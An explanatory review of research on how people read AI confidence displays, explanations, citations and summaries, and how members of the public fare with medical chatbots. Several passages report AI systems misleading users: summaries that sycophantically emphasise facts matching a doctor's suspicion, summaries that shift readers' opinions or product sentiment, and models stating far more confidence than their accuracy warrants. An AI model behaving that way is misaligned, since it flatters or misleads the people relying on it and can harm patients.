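A system can show confidence as a percentage, a category such as "high" or "low", a heat map, or a verbal hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". If it shows none of these, users have to guess how confident it is from the tone and detail of the answer.

A percentage is more precise than a category or a heat map, but users must know what it measures. A 5% probability of pneumonia is a confident prediction that the patient does not have it, whereas 5% confidence in a chatbot's answer means the answer is almost certainly wrong. A category is easier to read but hides the cut-off between "high" and "low". A heat map colours the parts of an image that look suspicious, which shows a radiologist where to look but not whether the suspicion is justified. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support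 Systems* wanted both a heat map and a confidence level, though one cared only "a little" about the latter.

Even the word "confidence" is ambiguous. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

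### Counting the same evidence twice

A user who reads the figure correctly can still combine it wrongly with their own judgement. Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain complaint have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. A doctor sees a white patch on a patient's chest X-ray that is six times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply the odds by six:

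1/4 × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60%

An AI that has analysed only the same X-ray also gives 60%. It started from the same 20% and picked up the same patch, so it has added nothing, and she should stay at 60%. If she treats its result as independent evidence, she multiplies by six again:

1/4 × 6 × 6 = 9, which is a probability of 9 ÷ 10 = 90%

The AI's 60% and her own were both right, but she is now far too sure. The second multiplication would have been justified if the AI had used separate evidence that was just as strong, such as a blood test she had not seen. She therefore needs to know what information the AI used.

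Double-counting can also move her in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives 40% instead. It has rated the same picture as less suspicious than she did, which is a reason to lower her estimate. But 40% is still above the 20% she started from, so if she takes it as independent evidence, it seems to favour pneumonia. The AI's odds of 2 to 3 are about 2.67 times the starting odds of 1 to 4:

1.5 × 2.67 ≈ 4, which is a probability of 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

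*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for treating an AI's advice as independent evidence when it may overlap with what the person already knows. The paper shows that this does no harm when the person and the AI have no evidence in common. Patriot operators may have made a similar mistake in 2003, when they grew more confident because several batteries reported the same missile.

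### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how radiologists combine an AI's probabilities with their own judgement. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The cases were 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays.

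The researchers showed radiologists X-rays alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each possible finding, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely it was and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two findings: an abnormally opaque area in the lungs and an abnormality of the heart or the middle of the chest.

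The experiment had three versions, because each way of comparing readings has a weakness:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, 15 in each of the four conditions. Nobody could remember an earlier reading, but nobody read the same patient with and without AI either.
- 33 radiologists read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then read them again with it.

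Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to estimate the probability of each one and counted a finding as present if the average estimate exceeded 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

Across all conditions, the radiologists' decisions matched the panel's verdict 73% of the time. The researchers compared them with the AI using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher probability than one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probabilities with the radiologists' unaided ones scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that was missing from the AI's.

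Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities were no more accurate on average than those who did not, although they moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's figures and took about 4% longer. The clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced radiologists' average error by 4%.

Gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a probability close to zero and got worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Extra information should never make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have combined the evidence wrongly.

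Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors in how radiologists used the AI. The first is that radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. In their model, ideal reasoning gives the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own judgement a weight of 1 each, but the estimated weights were 0.26 and 0.88. The second error is double-counting. Radiologists updated as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

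The two errors partly offset each other. With the estimated weights, the doctor in the example who agreed with the AI at 60% would raise her estimate to about 69% instead of 90%. If the AI gave 40%, she would raise it to about 65%, when she should have lowered it. The data show the same pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it reported higher probabilities than those who did not, when ideal reasoning would have lowered them.

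Underweighting alone cannot explain the losses, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. The researchers sorted the readings by how double-counting would affect a radiologist's answer. In 22.5% of readings, double-counting would push the answer the wrong way, and the AI increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 52.4%, double-counting would push the answer the right way but too far, and the error rose by 0.032. In the other 25.1%, it would push the answer the right way without going too far, and the error fell by 0.095. These results are fairly strong support for double-counting as the explanation, although the ideal answer in each case is itself a statistical estimate, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis.

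Lack of effort or training seems a less likely cause. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Before starting, participants saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and learned that the AI used only the image. Only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate.

The researchers conclude that, unless these errors can be corrected, hospitals should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its result. When the AI gave a probability near zero, it was more accurate alone than radiologists who used it. When it was uncertain, unaided radiologists did better. But the experiment only compared showing radiologists a probability with showing them no AI result, so it doesn't show whether a category or a heat map would have caused the same errors. The AI is also seven years old, and a much more accurate one would leave radiologists less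 to add.

### Learning to read a score

People may use a score better once they have seen how often it is right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's confidence in a series of judgements about moving dots and asked whether each judgement was correct. Some saw an overconfident AI and others an underconfident one, and they learned the answer after every trial. Over 50 trials, their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. People had more difficulty when high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, and 44% of that group failed to learn the pattern.

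Doctors rarely get such quick feedback, and sometimes never find out whether a reading was right. The participants could learn what 80% meant. They also had no evidence of their own to double-count, because there were equal numbers of dots in each colour.

In practice, radiologists treat an AI differently as they gain experience with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the positive flags, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the flags were reliable, or they may have stopped checking them so carefully. Patient deaths did not change, but that doesn't show which explanation is right.

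### The same advice with a different explanation

Many systems also show reasons or evidence for an output, which users may take as a sign of how far to trust it. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) published an experiment in 2024 that compared two types of explanation. The 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. The design was split evenly between drawing boxes around the suspicious areas and showing the X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested disease.

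| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| **Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right** | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| **Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong** | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, physicians made about half as many errors with the boxes as with the typical example, so the way the system presented a correct output made it more helpful. When the advice was wrong, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance, and the experiment included too few wrong cases to detect a modest harm. Physicians also accepted advice with boxes faster, whether it was right or wrong, so the boxes may have worked by making them less inclined to check it.

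Each piece of advice also came with a random confidence level between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, the boxes helped non-radiologist physicians only if the confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. The researchers had made the boxes more precise for high-confidence advice, so the percentage itself may not explain these differences. Neither the type of explanation nor the confidence level detectably changed how useful physicians thought the advice was. Asking users which display they prefer could therefore miss an effect on their decisions.

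An AI's explanation can be wrong even when its answer is correct. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that people did worse when a correct AI gave an explanation full of inaccuracies. It also reports that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when its answer was wrong. For example, an explanation might accurately describe a shadow on the lung and so make a wrong diagnosis of that shadow more convincing.

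Written reasoning had a larger apparent benefit in a 2026 experiment with 101 American radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave some of them diagnoses from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a brief diagnosis. But changing the format also changed GPT-4's answers. The step-by-step diagnoses were right in 80% of cases and the brief ones in 75%, so more accurate advice could account for much of the 7.2 points.

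Citations are another way to back up an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered each question alone, then saw the assistant's answer and judged whether its sources supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

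When a physician was wrong and the assistant was right, the physician switched to the assistant's answer 76.9% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34.0% of the time otherwise. When the physician was right and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one did. The study did not assign citations at random, and physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously. Still, relying on citations was reasonable, because the assistant was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians judged its answer supported, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

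### What readers infer from a chatbot's wording

Chatbots usually show no confidence score, although the underlying language model calculates a kind of confidence by assigning a probability to each possible next word, and so to each possible answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this internal confidence with the confidence readers inferred from the text.

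The researchers used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They greatly overestimated that chance for the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the overestimate may be smaller in everyday use.

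Readers could also hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, and the choice of questions does not explain this. The models' internal confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. The readers' estimates did so only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that did not reach readers.

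In a second set of experiments, 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers also varied the length of the answers. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and some answers contained only the expression of confidence. Readers trusted the more confident wording more, as one would hope. They also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

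The researchers then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these responses, readers' estimates were more accurate, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that a chatbot could convey its confidence in ordinary words, without a percentage.

But it did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions. Most lacked the knowledge to correct the model, and when they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Participants in the trivia experiments were also not allowed to look anything up. Readers who doubt an answer because of a hedge still need a way to find a better one.

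### Whether newer models know when they are wrong

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helps only if that confidence is accurate. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Some newer models do much better. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 6.9 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, close to a human tester's 5.3, but 34.4 for Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

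The latest models still differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In a November test reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), models had to name the author of a text and state their confidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers, and the Claude models generally understated their accuracy. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time. A user who learned to trust "80% sure" from one chatbot could be badly misled by another. Reliability may also vary by task, so a model that judges its accuracy well when naming authors may not do so equally well when giving medical advice.

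### Whether to show confidence at all

The main argument for showing confidence is that users can save their effort for doubtful answers. Warren's interviewees wanted to use confidence this way. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier medical research in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when an AI showed its confidence, but in that paper's own experiment, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer.

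Showing uncertainty can also make people more trusting. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people the same chatbot answers to eight difficult medical questions, four of them right and four wrong, and varied only the display. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single score, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument. The fourth saw a heat map that used darker red for words the model had assigned a lower probability. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

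| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 82.0% | 47.2% |
| **Single score** | 76.8% | 56.3% |
| **Score for each step** | 81.6% | 50.6% |
| **Word heat map** | 88.1% | 58.3% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% with the single score to 65.7% with no display. The heat map significantly raised agreement overall, by at least as much for wrong answers as for right ones. One possible reason is that a word can be improbable merely because the model could have phrased the sentence differently, so pale words do not guarantee a true claim. People who saw a score for each step clicked on links less often than those who saw no uncertainty information (32% against 56%), perhaps because the diagram made the answer seem already checked.

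The scores came from GPT-4o mini, a small older model, and the researchers did not select them for accuracy. The results are therefore stronger evidence against showing poor scores than against showing good ones. Even so, a developer could easily add such a display, believing it makes people more careful.

In the largest of these experiments, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various confidence indicators, sources or neither. The indicators slightly changed what people thought of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers regardless of the indicator.

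Hedging can also make people reject correct advice. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers. Suppose a chatbot hedges on 20 of 100 answers and half of those 20 are right. A user who rejects every hedged answer avoids ten errors but also rejects ten correct answers. If she asks a pharmacist instead, she loses only some time. But if she does nothing, and one of the ten correct answers was advice to go to hospital, the hedge has led to harm even though the advice was right.

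When a chatbot hedges, it should also suggest a next step, such as a test or a person to ask. For radiologists, Agarwal's results suggest hiding mid-range probabilities, which did harm, and showing those near zero. But a radiologist who knew this rule would take a missing score as a sign of a difficult case, and the experiment did not test how that would affect the reading.

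## Summaries that are accurate and still mislead

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because it can leave out important facts. A confidence score doesn't help with these omissions, since it applies only to what the AI has written. Language models now summarise patient records, product reviews and search results for people who may read nothing else.

Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan made this argument about medical summaries in the journal JAMA in January 2024. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) quotes their warning that differences in "summary length, organization, and tone could all nudge clinician interpretations". No single selection or order of facts is correct, and because language models generate text partly at random, both can change from one run to the next.

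EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* reports that when Goodman gave ChatGPT-4 identical prompts about identical discharge documents, the summaries listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the patient's history. Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also differed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or pneumonia.

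Goodman and her colleagues call the second effect sycophancy. *Say hello to sycophantic summaries and AI hallucinations* (McDonald, 2024) quotes their warning that such summaries could emphasise facts that fit what a doctor already suspects. The doctor might then take the summary as confirmation, although her own question had shaped it. The demonstrations used a small sample of documents and did not test whether doctors would decide differently.

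### An invented patient

Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department. She and her record are invented:

- Cough and breathlessness for three days
- Knee replacement three weeks ago
- Temperature 38.1°C, pulse 112
- Oxygen saturation 93% (95% or more is normal)
- Left calf swollen
- Chest X-ray: small patch in the right lung, either infection or damage from a blood clot

Here are two accurate summaries of it:

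| Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|
| A 58-year-old woman has had a cough and breathlessness for three days. She has a mild fever, and her oxygen level is close to normal. An X-ray shows a small patch in the right lung that may be an infection. | A 58-year-old woman is breathless three weeks after a knee replacement. Her pulse is fast, her left calf is swollen and her oxygen level is below normal. An X-ray shows a small patch in the right lung that may be damage from a blood clot. |

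A doctor who read only summary A would probably prescribe antibiotics, while one who read only summary B would probably order an urgent scan for a clot in the lungs, which can kill.

Summary A omits the operation, the pulse and the calf, while summary B omits the cough and the fever. Each gives only half of the radiologist's conclusion. "Close to normal" and "below normal" frame the same 93% differently. Neither summary shows that anything is missing, so a reader could easily take it as complete. A longer summary could include every fact and still mislead by mentioning the calf only in its last line, after a paragraph about the cough.

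It is debatable whether summary A is a correct output. Every statement in it matches the record, but it leaves out the operation and the swollen calf. Most doctors would insist on including both, and by that standard the summary is wrong. On the Vincennes, the altitude was correct wherever the screen displayed it. With a summary, the output is harder to separate from its presentation, because summarising mostly means choosing what to display. "Accurate" here means only that every statement is true.

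### False and overstated summaries

Some of the best-known failures of AI summaries were factual errors. In December 2024, an Apple feature that condenses phone notifications summarized BBC News alerts and falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

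A single wrong word can also matter. In another of Goodman's examples, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the AI's summary added "fever", which could lead a doctor to diagnose pneumonia. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a summary that changed the description of a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe".

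Summaries that overstate research are also wrong outputs. If a drug lowered blood pressure in 40 men over eight weeks, "the drug lowers blood pressure" overstates the result. "The drug lowered blood pressure in a small trial" is accurate, but a woman reading it would not learn that the trial included only men.

### How accurate summaries change opinions

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate AI summaries affect readers' opinions. They had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read factually accurate ones written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Everyone then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers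 scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| **Wikipedia** | 3.47 |
| **GPT-4o, default** | 3.57 |
| **GPT-4o, liberal framing** | 3.67 |
| **GPT-4o, conservative framing** | 3.36 |

The shifts were small, and the researchers tested only two events. The experiment also can't show which version was neutral, since Wikipedia's editors choose what to emphasise too. But GPT-4o shifted opinions even when nobody had asked it to take a side.

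In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) found larger shifts when a summary covered only one side. They showed 2,004 Americans a page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same 12 results: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Some pages also had an AI summary that drew only on these results but emphasised either the benefits or the harms.

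People who saw a summary of benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of harms rated it 0.40 points lower. The summaries contained no new information, so the shifts must come from selecting and repeating what was already on the page. Summaries of harms also made people less willing to consume the product, but the effect of summaries of benefits on willingness could be due to chance. Some of the material was factually wrong, so this is not purely a test of accurate summaries. Participants also couldn't click on the results to read more.

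Shopping experiments suggest that AI summaries can affect purchases. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that language models changed the sentiment of a text in 26% of their summaries, for example from negative to neutral. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers had 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review.

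That difference of 32 percentage points is far larger than we should expect from ordinary summaries, because the researchers chose examples with extreme changes in sentiment, such as from negative to positive. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), only about 1% to 2% of summaries of Amazon reviews changed from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would more likely put buyers off. Some of the summaries the researchers chose may also have been inaccurate.

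A summary's position also affects how much it influences readers. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged four products after reading an AI summary and customer reviews, in either order. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, and they often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. The researchers had made negative summaries by reversing the claims in positive ones, so that a camera's fast autofocus became slow. The experiment is therefore better evidence about placement than about accurate summaries. Xu and colleagues also found that summaries changed attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, though the effect was clear only for summaries about harms.

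A summary of a debate can also misrepresent how divided people are. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, tested summaries of simulated online discussions with 144 participants. According to Wang and colleagues' description of the study, readers of AI summaries mistook polarised discussions for balanced ones. Showing the correct percentage of commenters who agreed had the side effect of making participants conform more to the majority.

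### Comparisons with human summaries

People who write summaries also leave things out and frame what they keep. A tired doctor might well have written summary A. AI summaries should therefore be judged by whether they mislead more often than the ones they replace, and the direct comparisons have mixed results.

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records. They thought the AI's summaries were better at avoiding important omissions, and more of them would have accepted those summaries without edits. But they agreed that 92% of the clinician-written summaries had no superfluous information, compared with 41% of the AI's.

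*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) describes a study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which 22 physicians assessed discharge summaries for 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a language model had written them. They rated the two kinds about equally good overall. The model's summaries were more concise but less comprehensive, and they were more likely to contain errors, though the reviewers judged the potential for harm to be low.

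Length may explain much of the disagreement, since a longer summary has room for more facts. But a longer summary is not necessarily safer, because a doctor can overlook a swollen calf in it, just as she can overlook a serious warning among trivial ones.

Unlike a human summarizer, a single AI model can also repeat the same slant in thousands of records. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* compared several models' summaries of care records for men and women. Google's Gemma described women's health problems in softer language, made them seem less severe and sometimes omitted details of women's needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such differences. The study examined only the text, so it is unknown whether care workers would have made different decisions. A consistent slant is easier to find than a doctor's occasional lapse, because researchers can change only the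 patient's sex in a record and run the model again.

### How tests count omissions

A reviewer can find false statements in a summary by comparing each sentence with the record, but to find omissions she has to read the whole record and decide what the summary should have included. One shortcut is to ask the doctors who use the summaries. Kahl and colleagues collected comments from ten physicians on 147 AI summaries of patients' records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the comments were mostly positive, but that the physicians identified 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations, meaning statements that the record did not support. Busy doctors will notice only some of what is missing, so 46 is probably an undercount.

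Lin and colleagues built software that looks for omissions in AI summaries. They trained it on 3,500 hospital admissions to predict which sentences of a record a doctor would include in a summary. A language model then checks whether the AI's summary covers each of the 100 highest-scoring sentences, and the software flags any that are missing.

Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked flags for possible omissions in each of 25 summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one doctor judged 141 of the 250 flags (56%) to be meaningful omissions, but both agreed on only 71 (28%). Even counting only the omissions both agreed on, 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one. The doctors may have accepted the flags too readily, since each came with an AI-written explanation and the researchers included no decoys.

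The test also doesn't show how many omissions the software missed. To find out, doctors would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. The software also learns from doctors' summaries, so it will treat anything doctors habitually leave out as unimportant. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that software that writes up consultations most often omits patients' social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms that patients report. If doctors' summaries lack the same things, software trained on them won't flag these omissions.

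Tests like this do not check emphasis, order or framing. In the invented case, Lin's software might well flag the operation and the calf as missing from summary A. It would probably not flag the missing half of the X-ray report, because it ignores any source sentence that supports a claim in the summary, and the full report supports "may be an infection". It would also count the calf as covered if the summary mentioned it in the last line.

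Telling doctors about omissions may not help much either. In an experiment in Bedi, Lin and colleagues' *CARE* (2026), clinicians read records and edited AI summaries of them, with or without software that flagged possible omissions. Editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points in both groups. One reason may be that the clinicians found many of the omissions themselves, as they independently marked about half of the sentences the software had flagged. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because it scored only 70 edited summaries and used GPT-5 rather than a clinician to score them.

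### Whether patients have come to harm

No one appears to have documented a patient injury traced to an AI summary in which every statement was true. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, warns that a fluent summary may omit an allergy or an earlier treatment failure. However, it notes that there is less evidence on outcomes for AI that summarizes records than for AI that writes up consultations.

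Such a case would be hard to recognise. An investigator who compared the summary with the record would find no false statement, and would have to show that the doctor had relied on the summary and would have acted differently with another one. The doctor may also have had no reason to be suspicious. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports that some physicians disregarded AI summaries entirely after noticing what seemed to be minor inaccuracies, but Summary A contains no inaccuracies. Linking each sentence to its source would not expose the problem either, because the sources would support every sentence and no link would lead to the part of the record about the calf.

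Goodman and her colleagues want developers to test summarising software clinically before hospitals use it widely. A test could randomly assign doctors to read summary A or summary B, with the full record one click away, and count how many open the record and how many order the scan.

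## Chatbots that know the answer and users who do not get it

A person who asks a chatbot about her symptoms has to summarise her own case, and she can leave out a swollen calf just as an AI summary can. She then has to judge the reply without medical training. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients, cites a survey of people who use AI for health information, in which 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. A misunderstanding at that point can delay treatment.

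In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues report a randomised trial, led from the University of Oxford, that tested how well 1,298 people in the UK manage with a chatbot's help.

### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, ranging from a cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions the patient in each scenario might have. An answer counted as naming a relevant condition if it included at least one from their combined list.

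The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions that led them to choose it. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

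| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model alone named a relevant condition** | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| **Chatbot named one while talking to a user** | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| **Model alone chose the right course of action** | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in under 44.2%.

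The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users did, but with 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a difference of about five percentage points. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the control group's success rate on this task at more than 40%. The trial's abstract understates the control group's advantage, reporting only that chatbot users were "no better than the control group".

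### What users left out

When the models talked to users instead of reading the full scenario, the share of cases in which they named a relevant condition fell from about 95% to 69%. Users then named one in under 34.5% of their final answers. This second drop, of at least 34 points, was larger than the first and came after a correct suggestion had appeared on the screen.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the chatbot needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, and nine never did. With so few transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about a third to 70%.

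Participants had all the facts, but their scenarios also included irrelevant details, such as what the patient was studying at university, so they had to decide what to type. One user, whose scenario described gallstones, told the chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The user did not say where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot wrongly suggested indigestion, though it would probably have suggested gallstones if given the full description.

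Two other participants had the scenario about a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and a dislike of light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that user to go to an emergency room. The other left this out, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised resting in a dark room. Bean told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that very small differences in wording have very big effects.

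The small word mattered because sudden onset is one of the main signs that separate such a bleed from a migraine. A doctor would have asked about it. But a headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so the advice to rest was unsafe even given the incomplete description. Both the user and the model contributed to the failure.

### Why users could not pick the right condition

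The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of them were on the doctors' list. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right 34% of the time, so participants chose barely better than chance.

Users had little basis for choosing among the chatbot's answers, because most had no medical training and people are poor at judging a chatbot's accuracy from its wording. One participant still justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In two of the 30 transcripts, the chatbot began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details, which made the choice harder.

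Visible mistakes may also have led people to distrust good advice. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and also gave Australia's emergency number. Some users coped well with errors, such as one who redirected the conversation after Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone and then reached the right conclusion.

The scoring method probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. An answer got full credit for naming one relevant condition and lost none for wrong ones, so longer lists were more likely to score. If the models alone listed more conditions than the participants' average of 1.33, part of their 95% score came from longer lists. This doesn't affect the main reason for concern, which is that people with a search engine did better than people with a chatbot on the same question.

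### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often cite scores on licensing exam questions to support claims about a model's medical ability. Bean and colleagues gave the three models 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used set. For each scenario, they then compared each model's score on the relevant questions with the results of the people who had used that model.

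In all 30 comparisons, the model's exam score was higher than the share of users who named a relevant condition. In 26, it was also higher than the share who chose the right action. In several cases the model scored above 80% and its users below 20%. Higher exam scores were not associated with better results for users, though chance may have hidden a weak relationship because some conditions had few questions (tinnitus had six).

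Whoever writes an exam question has already done much of the user's work by choosing the relevant facts, putting them in order, and usually offering a short list of possible answers. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between these prepared cases and what patients actually bring. The exam also ends when the model answers, so it cannot measure whether anyone understood or used the answer.

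Simulated patients seem more realistic because they hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the participant. They gave it a scenario, told it to assume it had no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%.

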